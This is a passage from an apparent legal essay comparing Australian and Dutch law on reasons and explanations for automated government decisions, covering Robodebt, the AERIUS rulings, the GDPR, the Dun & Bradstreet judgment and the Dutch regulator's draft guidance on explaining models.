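Social security law already allowed the department's secretary to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, but it did not allow the department to calculate people's income the way it did under Robodebt.

The Robodebt scheme used a rule-based system. The Royal Commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, found that the rules were "extremely rigid" and stayed in place until someone changed them. In *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) contrast this comparatively simple algorithm with machine learning and argue that its harms were predictable.

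The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink program, compared the earnings people had reported with what their employers had told the Tax Office. Before Robodebt, compliance officers used this comparison to pick about 20,000 files a year for manual review, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, the department planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years with as little staff involvement as possible. If someone did not explain a discrepancy, or agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period of employment.

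The law made entitlement depend on what a person actually earned each fortnight. Someone might earn $13,000 in the first half of a year, then lose her job and receive benefits in the second half. If her employer's record covered the whole year, averaging would give her $500 in each of the 26 fortnights, including those in which she earned nothing, so she would appear to have hidden income while on benefits. Officials at the Department of Social Services had pointed out the legal problem in late 2014, before the scheme began. The 2015 Cabinet proposal avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging.

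The scheme also shifted the work of proof onto individuals, who had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Designers left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact.

Robodebt gave many people a hearing of sorts, since they received a letter and could reply. But some logged on and confirmed the annual income an employer had reported because the figure was correct, without any warning that the system would average it and raise a debt. They knew the information but not how the department would use it. Ms K would be in the same position if the agency asked her to confirm that she had moved house.

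### Deanna Amato's case

The arithmetic in Deanna Amato's case is public because both sides agreed on it in the Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019). Amato had worked at a café in 2011–12 and received a study allowance for the last part of that year. The department divided her annual earnings of $24,811 by 366 days and multiplied the result by 14, which gave $949.05 for every fortnight. It then replaced her reported income with this figure, calculated a debt of $2,924.28 and added a penalty.

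The process was only partly automated. A compliance officer ran the calculation, ticked boxes to confirm checking the file, and telephoned Amato twice without reaching her. The department then instructed officers to treat the averaged income as accurate enough to establish a debt. The process met the requirement in *Pintarich* because a person had reached a conclusion, but the officer's involvement did not correct the method.

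Amato had moved, and the letters went to her old address. She learned of the debt in January 2019, after the government had taken her tax refund of $1,709.87. She sued in June. In July the department used its legal powers to get records from the café and her bank, and in August it worked out that she had been overpaid by $1.48. It had also underpaid her by $486.64 in other fortnights.

The government conceded before the hearing that raising the debt by averaging, adding the penalty and taking the refund were all unlawful, according to her lawyers in Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019). Justice Davies made orders by consent on 27 November 2019. The Canberra Times reported that the orders recorded that the decision-maker "could not have been satisfied that a debt was owed" in that amount, and that no probative material supported it. *Court finds robodebt unlawful* (2019), in Information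 Age, reported that the orders described the conclusion that a debt existed as irrational in the legal sense. Because the parties agreed, no court had to decide a contested argument about averaging, but the government had already announced that it would stop raising debts on averages alone.

By then the scheme had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reports. A class action led to a further $112 million settlement, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

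### Would reasons have exposed the error sooner?

There is a good case that proper reasons would have helped people challenge the debts. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023) argues that the letters gave no basis for the debts, so people could not tell whether a debt was wrong and had great difficulty challenging it. An honest statement would have been easy to write: "We divided your annual income by the number of fortnights and assumed you earned the same in each." Any welfare lawyer could have compared that sentence with the statute. Because the rules were written down, no developer would have had to explain a model.

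Amato's experience complicates this. In March 2019 the department sent her a schedule that showed the calculation fortnight by fortnight. A compliance officer had just checked the debt and found a mistake in the starting date, but left the averaging unchanged. In April she agreed to a payment plan. The schedule accurately explained the arithmetic, but she needed legal help to find out that the arithmetic was unlawful.

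The department had already received good legal reasons from a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The department neither appealed nor changed its method, and the scheme ran for more than two and a half more years. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission she had not read a key 2017 ruling. She pointed out that the tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year. Some tribunal members also missed the problem, and the Commission found that another 114 decisions accepted averaging without considering the relevant law, according to The Canberra Times'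 *Like reading your own obituary*.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the judge in the class action, who thought that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions or appealing against them. Reasons in every letter would probably have brought more and earlier challenges, but they would not have stopped a department that was prepared to lose individual cases and carry on.

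A stricter duty might have done so. If officers had needed to record a finding of actual income for each fortnight, and the evidence for it, before raising any debt, in many cases they would have had nothing to write. The department would then have had to contact employers, as it used to, or invent findings. That check works because it tests whether officers have established what the statute requires, which doesn't depend on how the software works.

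### The Royal Commission's recommendations

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended in its *Report* (2023) that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services (recommendation 17.1). Under the same recommendation, people should have a clear path to review, departments should explain on their websites, in plain language, how the automated process works, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. The Commission also recommended that the government consider a body with power to monitor and audit automated decision-making, including its technical aspects, fairness and bias (recommendation 17.2).

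Neither recommendation would require an explanation of each decision. Publishing the rules would have been enough to reveal averaging, since any expert could have found that step. It would reveal less about a learned system, because an expert would have to test a large model on many cases to discover how it treats people who move house. An audit body with access to the model could run these tests, but might need the developer's cooperation to run them well. Recommendation 17.2 is therefore the more useful of the two for learned systems.

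The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. On these two, it agreed only to consider a legal framework and an audit body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. According to Parliamentary Counsel's guidance from November 2025, the Attorney-General's Department was developing standard provisions that other Acts could apply. The March 2026 version no longer mentions these provisions, but the government may still be planning them. Kate Chaney's bill of September 2026 would create a single standard without waiting for them.

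Carney has since argued, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, that the reforms protect individual rights better than before and show some promise, as yet untested, against systemic harm, but do little about the more powerful structural causes.

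## Reasons and careful preparation in Dutch administrative law

In the Netherlands, the Awb requires sound reasons for almost every decision a public authority makes, so Ms K would not have to find a separate statute that gives her a right to reasons, as she does in Australia. A Dutch agency that refused her claim would have to give its reasons with the refusal.

Article 3:2 of the Awb requires an authority preparing a decision to gather the necessary knowledge of the relevant facts and of the interests it has to weigh. Article 3:46 requires the decision to rest on sound reasons. Under the articles that follow, the authority must state those reasons when it announces the decision and, if possible, name the statutory provision it relied on. It may leave the reasons out if it can reasonably assume that nobody needs them, but it must still supply them to an affected person who asks within a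 reasonable time. It may also refer to an adviser's report, as long as the report contains the reasons and the authority makes the report known.

Ms K's refusal would breach both duties, because the agency never established her income and a score cannot replace that finding. As in Australia, she could win on these points without anyone explaining the model.

She also would not face the argument from *Pintarich* that a decision requires a person to have reached a conclusion. The Awb defines a decision as a written decision by an administrative authority that contains a legal act under public law. Verboeket and van den Brink read this definition as covering decisions that an automated system informs or makes. They cite a 2022 case in which the Amsterdam district court accepted a screenshot of a digital notification as a decision. But an authority's choice to use a particular system is not a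 decision under the Awb, so anyone who objects to the system as a whole must go to the civil courts, as opponents of the fraud-detection system SyRI did.

Neither duty refers to software, but the courts have worked out how both apply to it, mostly in disputes about noise, nitrogen and property values.

### AERIUS I

Nitrogen from farms, traffic and industry settles on nature reserves and damages sensitive habitats. By 2015, 118 of the 162 Dutch areas in the European Natura 2000 network had too much of it. Permits for farms, roads and housing had stalled because each applicant had to carry out a complex and costly assessment of the effects. The government responded with a national programme, the Programma Aanpak Stikstof, and a software package called AERIUS.

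The programme forecast how far nitrogen deposition would fall in the coming years and gave out part of that fall as room for new activity. A farmer who wanted to expand entered the plans in AERIUS Calculator, which worked out how much nitrogen would land on each hectare of sensitive habitat. If the result was no more than 1 mol per hectare per year (a mol of nitrogen weighs about 14 grams), the farmer normally needed no permit. Above that limit, the province could grant a permit if there was enough room left. Once only 5% of the room reserved for small projects remained, the limit dropped automatically to 0.05 mol.

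A local conservation group, the Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, appealed against six farm permits that the province of Noord-Brabant had granted in December 2015. One of its complaints was that outsiders could hardly find out which starting points, forecasts and calculations lay behind the programme and AERIUS. The case went to the Raad van State (Council of State), the country's highest general administrative court.

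In Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), the 17 May ruling known as AERIUS I, the court accepted that the software allowed efficient and partly automated decisions. But it found that people who wanted to challenge a permit had too little insight into the choices, data and assumptions behind it. They could not check how the province had arrived at the permit, or whether the protected areas would be safe. To them, the software was a "black box", which could put them at a disadvantage in court.

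AERIUS was open to everyone on a public website, with 190 factsheets about its methods and data, according to *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (Benhadi, 2019), an article on automated decisions in environmental law. The court still found many gaps. The factsheets did not describe how AERIUS allowed for farmers moving animals to farms near the Peel bogs. Nobody had explained where the assumed percentages of farms closing down came from, and the calculations behind the exemption for projects below 0.05 mol were missing. AERIUS Monitor, one part of the package, displayed an expected fall in nitrogen without making its causes clear.

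The court held that the ministers and the state secretary responsible for the programme had to publish their choices and the data and assumptions they had used. The publication had to be complete, timely and in a suitable form, and they could not wait for a request. People had to be able to assess the material, or have it assessed, and dispute it with arguments. The court also needed the material to review the permits. It gave the ministers and the state secretary a chance to fill the gaps.

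The province had granted the permits and was defending them, but the court placed this duty on the ministers and the state secretary, who had made the choices. The duty therefore extended beyond the deciding authority to the public officials responsible for the software. It's doubtful that an administrative court could give the same instruction to a private supplier.

AERIUS was a calculation model, not a learned system. People chose its equations, maps and forecasts, and decided how to combine them. Even where scientists had estimated a number from measurements, someone could explain what it stood for and why the model included it. The ministers already had most of what the court wanted them to publish, or could ask their experts for it.

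Two years later, the court rejected the programme for a different reason. In Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/3/R2* (2019), the ruling of 29 May in the same permit cases, it held that the programme could not serve as a basis for permits. European nature law requires certainty beforehand that a project won't harm a protected area, and the programme depended on benefits that were still uncertain.

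Benhadi traces the disclosure duty, which was not entirely new in 2017, to a September 2015 ruling about the southern ring road in Groningen. The minister had calculated traffic noise with Silence 3, a calculation model like AERIUS. At the hearing, the minister admitted that an expert could not check or reproduce the calculation without the model's coordinates, but argued that attaching them was not customary and that the objectors could have made an appointment to see them. The court held that the minister should have supplied the data unprompted, as an annex or in digital form, or, if neither was feasible, should at least have stated in the report where people could inspect them. Because the minister had done none of this, the decision breached the duty of careful preparation in article 3:2. The court reached the same conclusion about another noise study a year later.

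### AERIUS II

Full disclosure is difficult when a single calculation can fill more than a thousand pages. Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201602958/1/R6* (2018), the ruling of 18 July known as AERIUS II, dealt with this problem in a case about the Blankenburg link, a new motorway west of Rotterdam. The minister had used AERIUS Calculator to work out how much nitrogen the motorway's traffic would deposit on protected areas. The conservation society Natuurmonumenten and others argued that the minister should have published all the input, for example on a website, so that they could point out mistakes.

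The court divided the input into two kinds. Case-specific input is what the user enters for a particular project, such as the road type, the expected traffic for each vehicle class, the congestion and the speed limit. Standard input is built into the program and includes the map of sensitive habitats, the background nitrogen level and the weather conditions. The court treated the built-in calculation models like standard input.

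The minister must make clear, without being asked, which choices went into the case-specific input, but does not have to attach every map and table. Anyone who needs the standard data, or the case-specific data exactly as the minister entered them, must ask in good time and, if possible, specify which data they mean. The minister must then hand over the data or make them available for inspection.

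Natuurmonumenten lost on this point. The minister's assessment named the traffic model and the source of the other road data, and a separate study gave the calculated traffic for each road. The court considered that sufficient. The minister produced the complete input, about 1,500 pages of maps and tables, six days before the hearing. This was after the Awb's deadline, and the court refused to add so much material to the file at that stage. It did not blame the minister, because Natuurmonumenten had only made clear ten days earlier that it wanted everything. An experienced conservation society had trouble making the right request early enough, and a benefit claimant without a lawyer would probably find it harder.

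### Property values and the case file

A month after AERIUS II, on 17 August 2018, the Supreme Court, the highest court for tax cases, applied similar reasoning to property valuation. Dutch municipalities value property every year for tax purposes, often with the help of software. The court held that if a decision results wholly or partly from an automated process, the authority must enable the person concerned to check the choices, data and assumptions behind it and, if necessary, to dispute them. Otherwise the two sides would not be on an equal footing. The Raad van State had also been concerned about this equality of arms, but here the person trying to check the software was a taxpayer, not an organisation with its own experts.

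The Supreme Court's reasoning doesn't depend on whether people wrote the valuation rules or a developer fitted a model to past sale prices, so it should also cover learned systems. However, the case gives little guidance on what an authority would have to disclose about such a system.

The authority must also treat relevant electronic data as part of the case file. Under the Awb, it must let people who object to a decision inspect the documents relating to their case, and must send those documents to the court if they appeal. Verboeket and van den Brink cite the August judgment for the rule that these "documents" include relevant data in electronic form. In AERIUS II, the Raad van State had already taken the same rule from a Supreme Court judgment of 4 May 2018. The rule covers input data, graphs and images that the authority can make readable on paper or in some other way.

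An authority may keep documents confidential if there are compelling reasons. Verboeket and van den Brink explain that there are no such reasons if the Dutch Open Government Act requires the authority to make the documents public. It therefore appears harder for vendors to keep information confidential than under section 13A of Australia's ADJR Act, where it can be enough that they supplied business information in confidence.

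A later valuation case raised the question of what to do about a number that nobody can justify. The buildings were valued at the cost of replacing them, less a deduction for age that depends on the residual value, meaning what a building will still be worth at the end of its useful life. In an opinion published by the Parket bij de Hoge Raad (2023), an advocate general, who advises the Supreme Court independently, suggested looking for rules that would derive the residual value verifiably from objective data. If that proved impossible, it might be time to give up and define it as nil. The case didn't involve a learned system, but an agency could treat a learned model similarly by removing an input whose influence it can't justify.

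### The AERIUS duty and a learned model

AERIUS I and II require an authority to disclose choices, assumptions and data. The table applies these categories to the model that scored Ms K.

| Category | Examples from AERIUS | Ms K's model |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | The limit below which a project needs no permit | Which old claims to use, which facts to include, the general form of the formula, the cut-off of 0.60 |
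| Assumptions | How many farms will close | That investigators' findings on old claims were correct and representative, and that the same patterns still hold |
| Case-specific data | Traffic and speed limits on a new road | Her uneven income and her house move |
| Standard data and calculation models | Habitat maps, weather, the equations for how nitrogen spreads | The records of old claims and the four fitted numbers |

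The choices are the easiest to disclose. The developer decided what counted as an overstated claim and which facts about claimants to include, and could have decided differently. If AERIUS I applies, the agency has to publish these choices without waiting for Ms K to ask. It can do so only if the developer recorded them, so the duty puts pressure on developers to document how they build a model.

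The assumptions could be even more useful to Ms K. Suppose investigators used to check people who had moved house more thoroughly than other claimants. They would have found more overstated claims among movers, and the fitting procedure could have counted moving against people even if movers were no less honest. If the agency disclosed that it had assumed the old claims were representative, Ms K would have a reason to ask how investigators had picked them, and she could do so without understanding the mathematics.

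The fitted numbers are harder to classify. Nobody chose or assumed the extra 0.30 in Ms K's score. It most resembles the built-in calculation models in AERIUS II, which people get only if they ask. Ms K should be able to obtain it, because the noise cases required enough data for an expert to check and reproduce the calculation. But if she asked why the number was 0.30 and not 0.10, the agency could only answer that 0.30 fitted the old claims best. By contrast, someone who questioned the nitrogen programme's estimate of farm closures could expect an argument about farming.

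With a large model, an expert who had all the fitted numbers could rerun it and get the same score without learning what determined it. The agency would say that it had fully met the duty. Ms K could reply that the court in AERIUS I was not satisfied with a forecast that left its causes unclear. This is a good argument, but the comparison is inexact, because experts had built the nitrogen forecast from separate estimates and could look up what it was based on. For a large learned model, someone would first have to investigate what determined the score, and AERIUS I only requires an authority to disclose the choices it made and the data and assumptions it used.

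She also could not learn from a list of inputs which ones mattered. Benhadi describes a 2014 case in which someone had entered a correction for peak noise that the rules did not allow, but the noise software automatically ignored it. That program followed written steps, so someone could establish that the correction had no effect. A learned model can also give almost no weight to some inputs, and it may take some work to find out which ones.

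It is also unclear who must be able to understand the disclosure. The court in AERIUS I said that people may have someone else assess the material, which suggests that information only an expert can use may be enough. Verboeket and van den Brink read the case law as requiring more than technical transparency. In their view, authorities must be able to explain automated decisions to the citizens they affect. They cite social security cases from 2004 and 2006 for the principle that a citizen must be able to see which data an authority used and how those data relate to the decision. Those cases concerned a rule-based system for assessing disability claims. Applied to Ms K, the principle would require the agency to tell her about the combined effect of her income and her move. That principle is the best support in Dutch law for requiring someone to explain an individual score.

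Even with full disclosure, Ms K would have to show that something was wrong. In AERIUS II, the court repeated its view that every model is an abstraction and loses its validity only if its results differ too much from what one can reasonably expect in reality. The objectors had not shown this for the minister's traffic model. Ms K could use her payslips to refute a claim that she earned too much, but not to refute the model's score. A model that predicts overstated claims can be reasonably accurate overall and still be wrong about her, so showing that she was honest would prove little about the model. To challenge it, she would need its results for many claimants, which only the agency or the developer is likely to have.

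### A ban and a guideline

Dutch law goes further for partnerships that pool data for a weighty public purpose, such as the regional centres that combat organised crime and a body that looks for hidden criminal assets. Article 1.9(6) of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act (Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden) bars them from using algorithms, particularly self-learning ones, whose outcomes users can't trace and verify. Private companies can take part in these partnerships under extra conditions. According to Verboeket and van den Brink, a partnership must also have a person assess whether an automated result was produced carefully before presenting it. It must also explain the patterns, indicators or other logic behind its analysis in a way the public can access.

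The ban is binding law, and it puts more direct pressure on developers than a duty to give reasons. An agency that owes someone reasons can deploy an opaque model and try to explain its outcomes later, whereas a partnership may not use such a model at all. A developer who wants to supply a partnership therefore has a commercial reason to make its model's outcomes traceable. But the ban in article 1.9(6) applies only to partnerships under the Act, so it would not cover a model that Ms K's agency built or bought for its own use.

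How much the ban excludes depends on what "trace" means. If it means only that someone can rerun the model on the same data and get the same result, almost any learned system passes, including a very large neural network. If it means that someone can follow how the inputs led to the outcome, many fail. The second reading seems better, because a ban aimed particularly at self-learning algorithms would make little sense if nearly all of them could satisfy it by repeating the calculation. Even so, a partnership could argue that an approximate account of the main factors is enough, and the wording doesn't specify how accurate that account has to be.

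Guidelines published by the Ministry of Justice and Security in 2021 apply much more widely but are far less binding. Under them, authorities should not, in principle, use algorithms too complex to explain reasonably. The guidelines also cover algorithms that private firms develop for government. They work on a "comply or explain" basis, so an authority can depart from them if it explains why. An agency might argue that a complex model detects errors much better than a simple one. Ms K probably couldn't overturn a refusal just because the agency had ignored the guidelines, but she could use them to argue that it had prepared the decision carelessly.

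Some evidence suggests that courts would consider this kind of argument. The guidelines also stress the importance of assessing an algorithm's impact in advance. According to Verboeket and van den Brink, the Raad van State has hinted that an authority without such an assessment may find its automated decision harder to defend in court. Many authorities would have a problem if judges took this seriously. The Dutch audit office found no impact assessment for most of the AI systems that central government organisations reported in 2024, including a third of the high-risk ones.

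### Advice and reform

The Raad van State has also pushed for change in its role as adviser. On 31 August 2018, two weeks after the Supreme Court's valuation judgment, the Raad's advisory division published unsolicited advice on what digitalisation means for the relationship between citizens and the state, including a section on self-learning systems (Raad van State, 2018). The advice called for a stricter interpretation of the principles of good administration in digital settings, above all the duties of care and reasons, as quoted by Adriaansz (2019) in *Algoritmes & besluiten*, a master's thesis on decisions made with machine learning. An advantage of this approach is that courts can adopt it at once, without waiting for parliament. Adriaansz asks whether it is enough and considers other options, such as guaranteed human intervention, legal status for algorithms and stronger auditing.

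In *Digitalisering* (2021), the Raad van State's advisory division gave lawmakers six recommendations. It wants stricter requirements for correcting errors and for objections and appeals where agencies use complex algorithms. It also warns that translating complicated laws into complicated software can leave citizens, parliament and the courts unable to judge how the government applies the law. It further recommends that government should agree with suppliers beforehand on responsibility, data use, ownership of data and technology, maintenance and know-how, and should have enough technical knowledge of its own. An agency that follows this advice will be much better placed to get an explanation from a supplier when a claimant asks for one.

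None of this advice is binding. The advisory division is separate from the division that decides cases, so judges do not have to follow its call for a stricter interpretation. In its part of the 2021 publication, the judicial division discusses how courts could review algorithmic decisions and whether the existing rules are adequate, but it presents this as a contribution to the debate.

Writing rules for algorithmic decisions into the Awb itself would be the more permanent solution, but the government has moved slowly. Verboeket and van den Brink describe the Dutch approach as "wait and see", meaning that authorities first work with guidelines and the legislature can draw on their experience later. In their July 2026 letter to parliament, the state secretaries were still waiting for the study of algorithmic decisions and the Awb, so the reform appears to be at the research stage in late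 2026. For now, courts have to keep applying the general duties.

If a bill does follow, its effect will depend largely on its wording. The simplest option would be to copy the AERIUS formula into the Awb and require every authority to disclose its choices, data and assumptions. That would help people who don't know the case law and make the duty harder for agencies to overlook. But it would not solve the problem of Ms K's 0.30 unless the legislature also required agencies to find out how a learned model reached its output in the individual case.

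## European rights to an explanation in the Netherlands

In the Netherlands, Ms K also has rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data. The main issue under the Awb is whether the agency had sound reasons for refusing her claim. The GDPR lets her ask how two facts on her claim form became a score of 0.70, a question the Awb handles badly.

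The duty to answer falls on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data. For Ms K's claim, the controller is the benefits agency. A company doesn't become the controller just by building the model, so the GDPR, too, affects developers mostly through the agency.

### The ban on automated decisions and the Dutch exemption

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Regulators treat this as a ban with three exceptions. A controller may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will normally need the third exception.

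Article 15(1)(h) contains the right to an explanation. Someone subject to such a decision can ask the controller for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and for the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 also require the controller to provide this information without being asked. The right applies "at least" to decisions covered by article 22, so one could argue that it also applies when an official took part.

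Agencies that automate routine decisions can rely on article 40 of the Dutch act that implements the GDPR. It lifts the ban for automated decisions that are necessary to meet a legal obligation or carry out a public task, unless they are based on profiling. The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their economic situation, reliability or behaviour.

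Software that averages Ms K's payslips and compares the result with 2,000 applies a statute and hardly evaluates her, so article 40 probably covers it. Scoring how likely she is to be claiming too much is profiling, because the model predicts her reliability. If no official looked at her claim, the agency would need another statute to authorise the decision. Without one, the refusal would breach article 22 however well the agency explained it.

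Article 40 therefore covers many rule-based systems and excludes many learned ones, but there are exceptions. A points system for fraud risk that officials wrote by hand would still be profiling, whereas a learned system that only read the figures off a scanned payslip probably would not be. After a question about the automated handling of tax returns, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), had to clarify how articles 22 and 40 apply to government, which it did in its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024).

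An agency that relies on article 40 still seems to owe people an explanation. Article 40 makes an automated decision lawful, but the decision remains the kind that article 22 describes, and article 15(1)(h) applies to such decisions whether or not they are lawful.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The leading judgment on what "meaningful information" requires is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough.

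The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company replied that, because of a trade secret, it did not have to tell CK more than it already had. It had sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". But according to the Vienna court that later handled the case, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good, which is hard to reconcile with the decision to refuse her.

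That court appointed an expert to work out what information CK should get. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also have had to supply a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

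The Court of Justice held on 27 February 2025 that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. The controller must explain, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can understand which of her data the mechanism used. The controller must do this even if the system is complex.

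Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Article 22 also gives people the rights to express their point of view and contest an automated decision, and the court reasoned that they can't use these rights properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. CK might not have known what to dispute even after receiving everything on the expert's list.

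The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result. For Ms K, an answer along these lines might read:

> The system used two facts from your claim form: your income varied from month to month, and you had moved house. It did not use your average income. Your score was 0.70, and we refuse claims that score 0.60 or more. If your income had been steady, or if you had not moved, your score would have been 0.30 and we would not have refused your claim.

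This avoids dividing the combined effect between the two facts, since it only says what would have happened without each of them. It also tells her that the agency ignored her average income, which is her best argument under the Awb. But it doesn't tell her why moving house should count against anyone. To write the letter, the agency only has to rerun the model with different inputs, so it may not need the developer's help.

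The word "actually" matters as much here as in Australia's *Wingfoot* judgment. The company had to explain any difference between the assessment that led to CK being denied her contract and the one it had described to her, so an explanation has to be faithful to the assessment that was made. The judgment does not specify whether Dun & Bradstreet had fitted its formula to data, but the court's reasoning applies equally to rule-based and learned systems.

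It is less clear how CK could have checked that an explanation was faithful. The court did not require the company to give her the list of other people's scores. She could check her own data under a different part of article 15, but she would largely have to rely on a regulator or a court to check the logic.

A public agency might also try to limit the judgment to decisions based on a contract or on consent. The court derived much of its reasoning from the rights to human intervention, to be heard and to contest the decision, which apply expressly to those decisions. When a statute authorises the decision, as it would have to for Ms K, the GDPR leaves the safeguards to that statute. The agency would probably lose, because the court's ruling covers automated decisions within the meaning of article 22(1), including those a statute authorises, and the preamble to the GDPR lists an explanation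 among the safeguards that should exist "in any case".

### Trade secrets and the companies that hold them

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a country can't decide this with such a general rule. A controller that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case. The person may get to see only part of the information, but the controller can't simply refuse to tell her anything.

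A confidentiality clause protects a vendor less in the Netherlands than it can under section 13A of Australia's ADJR Act. A Dutch agency that had promised never to disclose how a model worked would still have to show that information to the Dutch data protection authority (AP) or a judge.

The case also shows that a developer can owe an explanation directly to the person affected. The phone operator turned CK down, but Dun & Bradstreet had to explain because it was the controller for the credit assessment. Under the earlier SCHUFA judgment, producing a score can count as an automated decision if someone else relies on it heavily. If a company scored people for its own purposes and sold the scores to Ms K's agency, she might be able to demand an explanation from that company.

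She could not do so if the vendor only ran the model on the agency's instructions, because the vendor would then be a "processor", not the controller. The GDPR still lets the AP demand the information it needs for its work from both processors and controllers. A developer that delivered the software and never handled claimants' data would be neither a processor nor a controller, so the agency would have to rely on their contract to get the explanation from it.

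### The AP's draft guidance

In April 2026, the AP published draft guidance on the right to an explanation in automated decision-making. It covers public and private organisations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026). The consultation closed on 26 May, and the tracker's last entry shows the AP processing the responses. The AP planned to publish the guidance "later this year", according to its workshop notice in CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, so the draft may still change. Courts need not follow even the final guidance, because it would only be the regulator's interpretation of the GDPR.

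The AP distinguishes a general explanation from a specific one. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), organisations should always provide the general explanation, usually before the decision, for example when someone fills in an application form. It covers the categories of data the system may use and the overall weight of each factor. The specific explanation concerns a decision about one person and is available on request. It must set out which of that person's data counted as factors, how heavily they weighed, what intermediate steps the algorithm took, such as calculating a score, and how the data relate to the decision.

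Ms K would therefore learn from the application form that the agency uses a model and that moving house can count against her. After the refusal, she could ask for her score and for what her two facts contributed to it. The agency would normally have a month to answer, or up to three months for a complex request, according to PPC Land (2026), a news site that covers online advertising and privacy law. The AP cites an Amsterdam judgment that found words such as "may" and "possibly" too unclear for an explanation. Its own example of a bad explanation is telling a loan applicant that she "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1".

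These rights depend on people using them, and many don't know they exist. In an AP survey of 1,480 Dutch residents, nearly two in five did not know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them.

#### From readable to opaque models

The AP arranges models on a scale from readable to opaque. At the readable end are systems with a few written rules, small decision trees and small regression models. Its example of a readable model estimates house prices in Groningen:

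price = 100,000 + 5,000 × floor area in square metres

According to PPC Land, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) thinks three properties make a model readable. The first is linearity, which means that a change in an input produces a proportionate change in the output. For example, if each extra square metre adds €5,000 to a price, anyone can see how floor area affects the price. The second is monotonicity, which means that increasing an input always moves the output in the same direction. The third is that the model should have few interacting factors.

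Ms K's formula is monotone, since neither fact ever lowers her score, but it isn't linear. Moving house adds 0.10 to the score if the person's income is steady and 0.40 if it is uneven. That is easy to explain in a sentence when there are two inputs, but if two hundred inputs interacted in this way, nobody could list all the combinations, let alone understand them.

The middle of the AP's scale contains systems with very many written rules, regression models with many variables, and large decision trees. Organisations can make these more transparent with additional techniques, which sometimes also work partly for neural networks. Some techniques, such as SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each factor contributed to an outcome. Others search for changes to the person's data that would have led to a different outcome.

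The AP doesn't think these techniques are enough by themselves. It cites an interdisciplinary study which found that none of them yet explains a decision completely enough to give the person control over it. A Finnish case in the draft shows why completeness can matter. An automated system rejected a man's loan application, and when he asked for an explanation, he discovered that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. If the system would also have approved a smaller loan, the lender could truthfully have told him only that, and he would have had no reason to suspect discrimination.

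Models such as large neural networks are at the opaque end, with many inputs whose effects are neither linear nor monotone. The AP finds that no current technique seems to explain an automated decision by such a model well enough. An organisation must therefore establish before deployment whether it can explain the decisions, and it shouldn't let the model make them if it can't. The AP wants organisations to plan for explanations from the design stage, by choosing a technique that suits the model, working out how staff will explain the results, and regularly evaluating whether this works.

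The guidance puts more pressure on developers than anything in the Awb. It affects which models they can sell, as does the Dutch ban on untraceable algorithms in data-sharing partnerships, but the guidance would cover any agency that makes fully automated decisions.

However, an agency with an opaque model has a reasonable defence. The Court of Justice suggested that telling people how different data would have changed the result could be enough, and an agency can work that out for any model by rerunning it with different data. The AP could reply that a few reruns of a large neural network don't describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", and that the court was discussing a credit assessment with a known formula. The AP's reading seems closer to the purpose of the right, especially after the Finnish case, but the court's wording is loose enough that a judge could accept less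 than the AP would require.

#### Language models and secrecy

The AP also says that agencies can't explain a language model's answer by asking the model why it gave that answer. Its example is a model that gives 3 as the square root of 9 and then explains that 3 times 3 is 9. The explanation shows that the answer is right, but not how the model arrived at it. In the AP's view, a language model can't evaluate its own parameters or training, so its account of how it reached an answer is not a valid explanation under the GDPR.

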